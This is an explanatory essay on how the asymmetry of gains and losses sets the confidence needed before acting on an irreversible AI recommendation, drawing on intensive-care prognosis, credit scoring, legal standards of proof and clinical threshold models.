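# Asymmetric Stakes and the Bar for Delegating Irreversible Decisions to AI Advisers

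## What it means to follow an AI recommendation that cannot be undone

An AI adviser is a system that recommends an action, which a person or institution then takes or declines. Hospitals, courts, banks and armed forces use such systems, and some of the recommended actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo them or that undoing them would cause a loss about as large as the original one. Sometimes a mistaken action would also do far more harm than a correct one would do good. The person or institution then has to decide how small the chance of error must be before acting on the recommendation. Most of the tools for making that decision come from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty.

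A patient in intensive care may still be in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest, even though the sedatives have worn off. A prognostic model fitted to the records of earlier patients estimates a 95% probability of a poor outcome, and the hospital must decide whether that is high enough to withdraw life support. Withdrawal would spare the patient weeks of burdensome and futile treatment if the model is right, but if it is wrong, someone who would have recovered dies.

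The case is close to current practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a review, describes a retrospective study in which AI gave accurate prognoses for cardiac arrest patients from clinical and laboratory markers. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that machine learning could give doctors a firmer basis for judging futility, while granting that futility remains a value judgement. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people in Germany who were still comatose 72 hours after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome and 68 a poor one. They note that most deaths after cardiac arrest happen after doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis. A wrong prognosis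 can therefore go unnoticed, because the patient's death seems to confirm it.

### Informing, advising and acting alone

An adviser that only informs supplies a fact or an estimate and leaves the choice open. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, built one for decisions about life support. They showed 25 hypothetical patients to each of 36 intensive-care doctors in Amsterdam and asked whether to continue treatment, continue it for a trial week, or withdraw it. They then fitted a statistical model to the answers. A doctor who enters a new patient's age, frailty, expected impairments and wishes sees the predicted percentage of colleagues who would make each choice (in one example, only 9% would continue). The percentage does not predict how the patient will fare. The tool gives no instruction, partly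 because its designers feared that it would reinforce majority opinion. Some human advisers also only inform. In the cardiac arrest trial described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, an outside physician gives a prognosis but makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support.

Most advisers go a step further and name the action. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. In some games the software only marked a critical moment, and in others it revealed the best move. Players who saw the move played better at that moment but worse in the moves that followed. Players who saw only the marker improved in both, though by less at the moment itself. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

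That player was delegating, which means acting on an adviser's recommendation without independently judging the case, whether or not a person formally approves the action. Delegating is not always a mistake, and in the chess games it produced the better move, but it makes the outcome depend on the adviser alone.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two causal roles a person can have in a decision process. A person is a "gate" if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and a "switch" if it runs anyway and they can only step in to stop or change it. On their account, a compulsory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine, so an adviser whose recommendations people always approve still differs in kind from a system that acts without approval.

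The causal difference is real, but it may not change how often things go wrong. Suppose an adviser makes 33 wrong recommendations. If the person who signs them off stops half, 16 or 17 wrong actions go ahead. If that person approves everything, all 33 go ahead, as they would with no reviewer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents and concludes that where approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than company policy states.

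An adviser that only supplies information can still make the decision in practice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan and sends it to lenders without recommending a decision. After a lender turned down a woman's application, SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU held that when a score plays such a decisive part, calculating it is already an automated decision under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The only way to tell whether an adviser is making the decision in practice is to check how often recipients depart from what it tells them.

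Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposes a similar test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, a decision is solely automated unless human involvement in it is meaningful. The reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, have the authority to change the outcome, and carry out the review before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unreviewed. Institutions do not always know whether their decisions are solely automated. The law firm Keystone Law (2026) quotes the ICO's conclusion, from talks with 30 employers, that many of those who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. Canada's federal rules avoid this problem by covering both solely automated decisions and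 those a human makes with a system's help. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only give an officer a score or a summary.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to indiscriminate use of the phrase "human in the loop". They accept that it suits some contexts, but argue that it gives an unwarranted sense of safety when applied to the decision systems that dominate today. That claim is sweeping, but it is hard to dispute their narrower point that the phrase describes a person's position in a process and not whether that person can or does change anything.

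In 2026 there is strong pressure to delegate decisions to AI. AI systems outperform specialists on some tasks, and a reviewer who overrules a better-informed adviser will usually be wrong, so reviewers learn to stop overruling it. The number of decisions adds to the pressure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest but slowest form of control, one that decays into rubber-stamping when cases arrive quickly. People cannot approve every action of an agent that plans and acts across a long task. Some developers have responded by reserving human attention for the most important steps. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", written specifications under which coding agents work without step-by-step prompting. It found human approval in 36% of them, concentrated on actions that were destructive,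 financial, external or on live systems. In war, whether a person approves a machine's proposal or merely supervises the machine bears on whether a use of force is lawful. Baum and Laux note that the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" have an especially long history in the debate over autonomous weapons.

### Counting right and wrong recommendations

Judging how good an adviser is requires counting its errors, which are of two kinds. The table uses a hypothetical group of 1,000 comatose patients and an adviser that either recommends withdrawing life support or makes no recommendation. Withdrawal counts as warranted if the patient would have a poor outcome even if life support continued. The proportion of poor outcomes, about 67%, comes from Goetze and colleagues, but the adviser's performance is invented.

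| | Withdrawal warranted | Withdrawal not warranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommends withdrawal | 402 | 33 | 435 |
| Adviser makes no recommendation | 268 | 297 | 565 |
| Total | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of cases in which acting is right, here 670 of 1,000, or 67%. A *false positive* is a recommendation to act when acting is wrong, and a *false negative* is a failure to recommend acting when acting is right. There are 33 false positives and 268 false negatives.

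*Sensitivity* is the share of warranted cases that the adviser flags: 402 of 670, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of the other cases that it leaves alone: 297 of 330, or 90%. Neither figure answers the question that the doctor at the bedside has, which is how likely this recommendation is to be right. For that one reads along the top row. The adviser recommended withdrawal 435 times and was right 402 times, so its *predictive value* is 92%. (That figure would change with the base rate, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.)

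*Calibration* is how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. This adviser made 33 errors in 435 recommendations, so it would be well calibrated if it attached 92% confidence to each one. If it attached 99%, a doctor would expect only four or five errors.

*Expected value* is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. G is the gain from acting when the recommendation is right, and L is the loss from acting when it is wrong, both measured against not acting. If G is 1 unit and L is 10, following all 435 recommendations yields 402 × 1 − 33 × 10 = 72 units, or about 0.17 per recommendation, so the hospital does better to follow them than to ignore them. If L is 20 instead, the total is 402 − 660 = −258 units, and the hospital would do better to ignore the adviser, even though its record is the same. Accuracy figures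 alone are therefore not enough for the hospital to decide whether to follow the adviser.

The column headings also hide a judgement about which outcomes are poor. Goetze and colleagues counted as poor any result from 4 to 6 on a standard disability scale, where 6 is death. Of their 68 patients with poor outcomes, 43 had died within the year, but 9 were alive at level 4, unable to walk or look after themselves without help. Some people would want to live in that condition, and for such a patient the study would count a false positive as a correct recommendation.

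### Degrees of irreversibility

Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and withdrawing life support is an extreme case. In other cases, it depends on how much of the loss can be recovered, how soon, with how much money and effort, and by whom.

A lender can reverse a loan refusal the next day, but OQ lacked the means to get hers corrected. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data behind her score and to erase entries that she said were wrong. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the elements and their weights as trade secrets. Her lender could not help, because lenders generally do not have the information that would explain a score. She complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023 on a point of interpretation that the German court had referred to it. A correction after five years may come too late if the loan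 was for a particular house.

Official rules reflect such degrees, though unevenly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts decisions into four levels, from impacts that are "reversible and brief" to impacts that are "irreversible and perpetual", and at the higher levels a human must make the final decision. Departments determine the level with a questionnaire, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which adds up points from six areas of risk. Reversibility is part of the "impact" area, which is worth at most 52 of the 169 points. A system that scored all 52 and no points elsewhere would score 31% and fall in Level II, "moderate impact". Irreversibility therefore cannot by itself lift a decision to the top level, although no real system would score zero in every other area.

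Article 7 of the EU's AI Act lists criteria for adding uses of AI to the high-risk category, including how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. Under the wording reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)*, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This guards against overly optimistic claims that harm can be repaired, but it also puts a sprained wrist and a death in the same class.

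Not acting can be irreversible too. In the intensive-care case, a hospital that continues treatment today can still withdraw it next week, but it cannot reverse a withdrawal. The doctors in the study by Thoral and colleagues seem to have used the trial week in this way, choosing it most often when the prognosis was uncertain. Yet a patient who was never going to recover has then spent a week on a ventilator, and that cannot be undone. When an alarm warns a pilot of a mid-air collision, holding course is the irreversible choice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) borrows the word "drift" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit to describe how people enter a future through inertia or the momentum of a procedure, without ever confronting the choice. A clinic that lets a recommendation for early surgery lapse until the tumour is inoperable has drifted,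 and the patient's loss is as permanent as one from a botched operation.

### High stakes and asymmetric stakes

People often call a decision "high stakes" when its stakes are either high or asymmetric. Stakes are high when much depends on the decision either way, and asymmetric when one kind of error is much worse than the other. The *loss ratio*, L divided by G, measures the asymmetry.

Suppose a surgeon has time for only one of two emergency operations and is about to begin the first when an adviser recommends the second. Switching saves a patient who would have died if the adviser is right, and kills one who would have lived if it is wrong. A life is at stake either way, so the loss ratio is 1, and the surgeon should switch if the adviser is more likely right than wrong. Now suppose an agent recommends deleting a folder of photographs because it holds only duplicates. A correct deletion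 saves a few cents of storage, but a wrong one destroys the only copies. Much less is at stake than in the surgeon's decision, yet the loss ratio may be in the thousands.

The asymmetry can also favour acting. A pilot who obeys a false collision alarm makes a needless manoeuvre, but if the pilot ignores a true one, everybody on board may die. L is then much smaller than G, and the pilot should obey even an alarm that is usually false. Withdrawing life support is at the other extreme for anyone who thinks that ending the life of a patient who would have recovered is far worse than prolonging a treatment that fails.

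When the stakes rise but their ratio stays the same, there is good reason to put more effort into finding out who is right, because each avoided error is worth more. The confidence needed to act does not change. In the simplest case, the *action threshold*, the lowest probability of being right at which acting beats not acting, is L/(L+G), where L is the loss if the action is wrong and G is the gain if it is right. Multiplying both by a thousand leaves the threshold unchanged, so a decision about a life can require the same confidence as a decision about a folder of photographs.

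## How gains and losses set the probability needed to act

The action threshold comes from comparing the average result of acting with the result of not acting. Let p be the probability that an adviser's recommendation is right. Acting brings the gain G with probability p and the loss L with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pG − (1 − p)L. Not acting is the baseline and counts as zero. Acting is therefore the better choice when

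pG > (1 − p)L.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pG > L − pL. Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + G) > L, and dividing by L + G gives

p > L/(L + G).

The right-hand side is the threshold, p*. At exactly p*, the two choices are equally good. Rearranging the inequality gives p/(1 − p) > L/G, so the odds that the recommendation is right must exceed the ratio of loss to gain. If a wrong action loses nine times what a right one gains, the odds must be better than nine to one.

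In the invented intensive-care example, a loss ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 10/11 (91%), and a ratio of 20 gives a threshold of 20/21 (95%). The adviser's predictive value of 92% is above the first threshold but below the second.

| Loss ratio (L/G) | Action threshold | Highest tolerable share of wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
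| 99 | 99% | 1 in 100 |

The thresholds are close together near 100%, where a difference of a few percentage points means a large proportional change in the error rate. An adviser that only just meets the 95% standard would have to make a fifth as many errors to meet the 99% standard.

When G is larger than L, as with the pilot's collision alarm, the threshold is below 50%. If L is 1 and G is 19, it is 1/20, or 5%. Many doctors face stakes of this kind.

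### Treating a patient who may not be ill

Pauker and Kassirer (1975), in *Therapeutic decision making*, worked out when a doctor should treat a patient who may or may not have a disease, supposing that some doubt remains after all the appropriate tests. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the derivation. It starts from four outcomes, each with a utility, a number for how good the outcome is:

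| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats | U1 | U2 |
| Doctor does not treat | U3 | U4 |

If p is the probability of disease, treating has an expected utility of pU1 + (1 − p)U2, and not treating has pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Treating is better when p(U1 − U3) > (1 − p)(U4 − U2). Pauker and Kassirer called U1 − U3 the benefit of treatment, B, and U4 − U2 its harm, H, and derived a threshold of 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(H + B). This is the same as L/(L + G), because B is the gain from treating when treatment is warranted and H is the loss from treating when it is not.

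*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) applies the formula to a patient who may have a clot in a deep vein. Without treatment, a patient with a clot has a 10% chance of dying in the short term. Blood-thinning drugs cut that to 2%, but they also give a patient without a clot a 1% chance of fatal bleeding. The benefit is 8 percentage points and the harm is 1, so the threshold is 1/9, or about 11%. A doctor should therefore treat even a patient who probably has no clot, as long as the chance of one is above 11%. If the doctor knows only that the ratio of benefit to harm is between 15 to 1 and 5 to 1, the threshold lies between about 6% and 17%. The decision is clear if the patient's chance of a clot is outside that range, and other considerations can settle it if the chance is inside.

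### The size of the stakes and their ratio

Multiplying the gain G and the loss L by the same factor leaves the probability needed to act, L/(L + G), unchanged, so higher stakes do not by themselves require more certainty. The widespread belief that they do persists because in many real decisions L grows faster than G as the stakes rise, which raises the required probability.

A credit card example shows this happening. It comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper on computer programs that sort cases into classes when some mistakes cost more than others. Approving a legitimate payment earns the card company 2% of the amount, and refusing one annoys a customer, which Elkan prices at $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while refusing it is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. For a payment of x dollars, then, approval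 has a G of 20 + 0.02x and an L of 20 + x, both measured against refusal. These figures yield the following thresholds:

| Payment | G | L | Loss ratio | Probability of being legitimate needed to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20.20 | $30 | 1.5 | 60% |
| $100 | $22 | $120 | 5.5 | 85% |
| $1,000 | $40 | $1,020 | 25.5 | 96% |
| $10,000 | $220 | $10,020 | 45.5 | 98% |

The required certainty rises steeply at first, because the potential loss grows with the payment while the gain barely changes. For very large payments, the fixed $20 becomes negligible and the ratio of loss to gain approaches 50, so the threshold never exceeds 50/51, or just over 98%. A payment of $1 million therefore requires almost the same certainty as one of $10,000.

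Elkan's general rule is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost, even when another class is more probable. For two classes, this gives the same threshold as before. Standard learning methods instead aim for the highest accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. An adviser built that way recommends whatever is more likely to be right, and so treats both kinds of error as equally bad even if its users do not. Elkan recommends training the program on the data as given, having it estimate probabilities, and applying the costs afterwards. The free machine-learning library scikit-learn now has a tool that picks the cut-off with the lowest cost, based on the costs the user supplies. A hospital or bank that receives only a recommendation, without a probability, cannot make this adjustment, because the recommendation already reflects somebody else's loss ratio.

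Elkan also warns against measuring gains and losses from different starting points. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, and the 1 is a profit it never made. A bank with four customers, one for each combination of applicant and decision, ends up 4 down, while a bank that lends to four reliable borrowers ends up 4 ahead. The difference is 8, but the published costs put it at 6. This mistake doesn't change the threshold for lending, which is still 5/6, or 83%, because the difference between lending and refusing is still right for each type of applicant. But if the bank counted the same profit twice, as a gain from lending and as a cost of refusing, G would be 2 and the threshold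 would drop to 71%.

### Standards of proof

Courts have long demanded more certainty for a criminal conviction than for a civil judgment, and the American legal scholar John Kaplan argued in *Decision Theory and the Fact-Finding Process* (1968) that the difference reflects the relative harm of the two mistakes a court can make. Ligertwood (1976), in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, goes through his derivation. If Di is the harm of convicting an innocent person and Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt, P, satisfies P·Dg > (1 − P)·Di, which gives P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di). Here conviction is the action, Di is the loss L, and Dg is the gain G. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is one half, which matches the "balance of probabilities" standard used in most civil cases.

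The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". This loss ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. Teichman (2018) quotes two stricter versions, Benjamin Franklin's with a hundred guilty persons, which would give 99%, and Maimonides's with a thousand, which would give 99.9%. Judges seem closest to Blackstone, but they disagree widely. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019) report a survey in which judges put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90% on average, with answers from 50% to 100%. Fourteen judges chose 80%, which implies a loss ratio of 4, and thirty-one chose 95%, which implies 19. Twenty-one chose 100%, which no finite loss ratio can produce.

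Getting from Blackstone's maxim to 91% requires several assumptions. One is that he was comparing harms, although his words compare numbers of people. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that a 91% threshold can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them apart. Suppose that, on the evidence, 800 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty and another 200 are each 2% likely to be. A court that applies the 91% threshold perfectly will convict all 800, including 40 innocent people, and acquit all 200, including 4 guilty ones. That is ten innocent people convicted for each guilty person freed, the reverse of Blackstone's ratio. The threshold still gives the least harmful decision in each case if a wrongful conviction is ten times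 as bad as a wrongful acquittal. But it does not guarantee any particular ratio of errors, so an institution that promises the public one has to check it separately.

The 91% figure also depends on treating Di and Dg as differences between outcomes. The difference in value between acquitting and convicting an innocent person has to be ten times the difference between convicting and acquitting a guilty one. Ranking one error as the worst outcome is not enough to justify a high threshold. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, gives an example in which a juror assigns 1 to convicting the guilty, 2/3 to acquitting the innocent, 1/2 to acquitting the guilty and 0 to convicting the innocent. L is then 2/3 − 0 and G is 1 − 1/2, so the threshold is 4/7, or 57%, and the juror would convict on evidence that most people would find shockingly thin.

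Tribe's deeper objection is that the harm of a wrongful conviction is not fixed. It depends on the process, since lynching an innocent man is worse than mistakenly convicting him after a fair trial. It may also depend on the probability of guilt, because convicting someone who seemed barely more likely guilty than not is worse than convicting someone whose guilt seemed certain. If so, Tribe argues, there may be no single threshold. The 1996 article has a good answer to the mathematical part of this objection. Suppose the harm of a wrongful conviction falls linearly as the probability of guilt, P, rises, and the harm of a wrongful acquittal rises linearly. The advantage of convicting over acquitting is then a quadratic function of P. It is negative when P is 0 and positive when P is 1, and a quadratic can cross zero only once between two such points, so there is still a single threshold. The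 algebra does not address Tribe's other worry, that a court shows less respect for the accused when it openly accepts a one-in-twenty risk of punishing an innocent person.

Kaplan's formula also allows a different standard for each defendant. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13*, a set of course notes on his article, quotes him as saying that the required probability should vary with the crime "and indeed with the particular defendant". Ligertwood gives the example of a man with a criminal record, no job and no family who is accused of one burglary in a series. If he committed them all, acquitting him would do great harm, and a jury might decide that a wrongful conviction would do him little harm. It could then convict on slight evidence. Criminal law does not allow this and applies one standard to everyone. Thresholds for an AI adviser would have the same problem if they were adjusted to each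 person's losses, because they would demand less evidence against people whose losses the decision-maker rates as small.

### When the assumptions fail

The simple formula compares acting with not acting, but many decisions offer something in between. Suppose a full course of treatment gains 10 units if the patient is ill and loses 10 if not, so its threshold is 50%. A half course gains 6 and loses 2, so it beats doing nothing once the probability of illness passes 2/8, or 25%. Moving from the half course to the full one adds 4 to the gain but 8 to the loss, so the full course is the best choice only above 8/12, or 67%. Having a moderate option therefore raises the threshold for the drastic one. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds another intermediate option to the model, a further test. If waiting would bring new information, an irreversible action needs a higher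 probability than p*.

People also usually don't know L exactly. The average loss is enough, because expected value is itself an average, but the losses have to be averaged before the threshold is calculated. Suppose that G is 1 and that L is equally likely to be 1 or 19. The average loss is 10, so the right threshold is 91%. Averaging the thresholds for the two losses, 50% and 95%, would instead give about 73%, which is too low. Someone who acted at 80% would lose 1.2 units per decision on average. The average should also cover only the cases in which the adviser is wrong, which may be unusual. If a prognostic model errs mostly on young patients, the average loss across all patients understates L.

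A calculation can also count the same risk twice, once in the probability and once in the gains or losses. Djulbegovic and colleagues illustrate this with rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents clots, in patients who have already had one. In the trial they draw on, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, against 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of about 81%. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8 percentage points. When they entered the 7.1% as part of the benefit and calculated how probable the disease had to be, they got a threshold of 83%, far higher than doctors use. The disease here was a new clot, so they had counted the risk of a clot twice. The doctor needs to know how high a patient's risk of another clot must be before the drug is worthwhile. Since the drug removes about 81% of that risk, the benefit and harm balance when the risk is 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%.

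That figure treats a clot and a bleed as equally bad. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. For someone who thinks a clot is 22 times worse than a bleed, the threshold is 0.3%. An AI adviser whose "risk score" combines how likely a harm is with how serious it would be can lead to the same double counting, because a user who then applies a loss ratio counts the seriousness twice.

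### Risk aversion and ruin

So far this section has treated a loss of 64 units as exactly 64 times as bad as a loss of one. A risk-averse person would count it as worse than that, and prefers a certain result to a gamble with the same average. Suppose a firm has 100 units of capital and values any amount at its square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. An adviser recommends an investment that would raise the capital to 121 if the advice is right and cut it to 36 if it is wrong. In money, L is 64 and G is 21, so the threshold is about 75%. But the firm values 100 units at 10, 121 at 11 and 36 at 6, so L is 4, G is 1 and the threshold is 80%.

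Risk aversion can favour acting over holding back. In *Risk Preferences*, Felder and Mayrhofer (2014) show that it lowers the threshold for effective medical treatment, because treatment rules out the worst outcome, which is being ill and untreated. If a patient's health is 100 when well and untreated, 81 when well and treated, 64 when ill and treated, and 9 when ill and untreated, the threshold without risk aversion is 19/74, or 26%. Taking square roots to represent risk aversion changes the values to 10, 9, 8 and 3, and the threshold falls to 1/6, or 17%. In *Patient Preferences and Treatment Thresholds under Diagnostic Risk*, Krieger and Mayrhofer (2012) studied such choices in a laboratory by finding the point at which each participant was indifferent between treating and not treating, and they observed risk-averse behaviour. Someone who calls for caution about an AI recommendation therefore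 needs to say which choice could lead to the worst outcome.

Ruin is the extreme case. If a wrong investment would wipe out the firm's 100 units, the threshold is 83% in plain money and 91% with square roots. If the firm values capital by its logarithm, another common choice in economics, having nothing is infinitely bad and no probability short of 100% is enough. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list a finite cost of unnecessary treatment among the assumptions of Pauker and Kassirer's model, and an infinite loss breaks that assumption. Ruin also prevents later gains, so the firm risks everything it would have gone on to earn as well as its present capital. A firm that risks ruin on 14 separate recommendations, each 95% likely to be right, has slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all.

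Defenders of the formula can reply that L, the loss from a wrong decision, should include all of this, both the firm's future earnings and its dislike of risk. The usual way of assigning utilities already accounts for that dislike. In the method Tribe describes, a juror rates an outcome by comparing getting it for certain with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and adjusts the odds until the two seem equally attractive. A cautious juror will demand better odds before gambling. Because the utilities already include that caution, adding a safety margin to the threshold afterwards would count it twice.

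The reply works well for large finite losses but fails for infinite ones, because not acting usually carries some chance of ruin too, and the formula cannot compare two infinite losses. But hardly anyone behaves as if ruin were infinitely bad, since firms accept small risks of bankruptcy and people accept small risks of death every day. A very large finite L describes their values better. A more practical weakness is that L is easy to adjust. Decision-makers can always find a loss big enough to reject a recommendation they dislike, or reasons to think the loss is small when they like it. Tribe saw the same danger in jury trials, where hoping that the accused is guilty could distort both how a juror reads the evidence and the standard of proof the juror applies. It is safest to settle G and L before the adviser gives its recommendation.

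## Measuring the losses and deciding whose count

The action threshold depends on the loss ratio, which no dataset contains. Hospital records can show how many comatose patients recover and how long the others spend on a ventilator, but somebody has to judge how many weeks of futile treatment would be as bad as the death of one patient who would have recovered. In the 1950s, two philosophers of science disagreed about whether the expert who supplies the evidence should make that judgment.

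### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

People who denied that science is value-free used to point out that scientists choose which problems to study and have human biases. Defenders replied that the choice of problem comes before the science starts, and that biases are faults to be reduced. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought the defenders had the stronger argument, and looked for a value judgement inside the scientific method itself.

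Rudner argued that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their job, because that job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. For example, we should want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

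Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample make it 98% probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That may be enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who accepts the batch does not meet the doctor's standard, and one who always applies the strictest standard denies the vet a usable vaccine. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own values.

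Rudner had anticipated this move. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other, but he conceded that this was one of the most serious objections to his view.

His division of labour suits AI advisers quite well. A model can compute a probability without anybody having to accept it as true, and users can check its calibration against later outcomes. A probability also leaves the loss ratio to the user, but it still contains other value judgements. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, find such judgements in a simple equation that estimates kidney function and helps determine who can have a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result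 according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to improve accuracy, but hospitals objected that it could delay transplants. A doctor who received only the final estimate could not have corrected for that by choosing a different threshold. Steele goes further in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, arguing that Rudner's conclusion holds for anyone who advises policymakers, whatever form the advice takes.

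### Eliciting a loss ratio

Researchers have several ways of asking people how bad they think an outcome is. Yu and colleagues describe the standard gamble, the method that Tribe's juror used to rate verdicts. Suppose a patient has no preference between some years in poor health and a gamble with an 80% chance of as many years in good health and a 20% chance of death. Poor health is then worth 0.8 to that patient, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for good health. In a time trade-off, people say how many years in good health would be as good as, for example, ten years in poor health, and an answer of eight again gives 0.8. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options and researchers infer the values from their choices. Researchers have also used similar trade-offs in surveys to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. Answers to all these questions can change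 with the wording.

Researchers can also elicit the threshold more directly. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tried this with postgraduate students, most of them doctors. Each group listed the harms of acting when they should not and of not acting when they should, then rated and discussed them. Each student then divided 100 points among the harms. The share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly is the threshold, because it equals L/(L+G). Some students also read descriptions of individual patients, called clinical vignettes, and said whether they would act. For the vignettes, the threshold is the probability of disease at which half of the answers would favour acting.

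| Decision | Threshold from group weighing | Threshold from vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat for drug-resistant tuberculosis | 50% to 53% (four sessions) | 36% |
| Isolate a possible early COVID-19 case | 43% | 24% |
| Switch to second-line HIV drugs | 24% and 42% (two sessions) | not tested |

For COVID-19, the weighing implies a loss ratio of about 0.76 and the vignettes one of about 0.32, so the choice of method more than doubled the weight on needless isolation. The two HIV groups differed by about as much. The group with the lower threshold had listed four harms of switching wrongly and seven of failing to switch, while the other had listed seven and six. A facilitator who prompts a group to think of one more harm may therefore move its threshold. Jacobs and colleagues also noticed students insisting on the importance of avoiding death even where a wrong decision would rarely cause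 one, although a harm's weight should reflect its probability as well as its severity. With vignettes, doctors may simply repeat the guidelines they learned. There is no gold standard for judging which method is closer to the truth, so an institution that elicits a ratio should treat it as a range and check whether its decision changes within that range.

### Regret and the thresholds doctors use

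Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested whether doctors act on thresholds and, if so, which ones. They surveyed 41 people, 39 of them practising physicians, about six hypothetical patients presented in random order. Three patients might have had a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs), and three had acute myeloid leukaemia that might relapse.

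The study compared three models. The expected-utility threshold used benefits and harms from the medical literature. The regret threshold used the same formula but replaced the published figures with the regret each physician expected to feel. Physicians marked on separate scales how much they would regret withholding a treatment that would have helped and giving one that did needless harm. The third model was based on dual-process theory, which holds that people think both intuitively and analytically. It started from the expected-utility threshold and raised it if the physician would regret needless harm more than a missed benefit, or lowered it if the reverse was true. The size of the change depended on how strongly intuition dominated.

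All three embolism patients had a 50% probability of a clot, but the ratio of benefit to harm differed:

| Benefit divided by harm | Expected-utility threshold | Physicians who would treat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 39% |

The leukaemia cases showed the same pattern, with 88%, 66% and 20% choosing treatment as the threshold rose. Physicians therefore responded to benefits and harms in the direction a threshold model predicts. The dual-process model matched their choices best. Its odds of matching a physician's decision were about 2.6 times those of expected utility and 1.75 times those of regret. (The article swaps these two figures, as their confidence intervals show.) Regret did slightly better than expected utility, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

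This is weaker evidence against expected utility than it seems. When benefit equalled harm, the threshold and the probability of a clot were both 50%, so expected utility favoured neither choice. The analysis counted this tie as favouring treatment, so it classed the 25 physicians who declined as disagreeing with expected utility. The other two models also had an advantage because they used each physician's own ratings of the patient.

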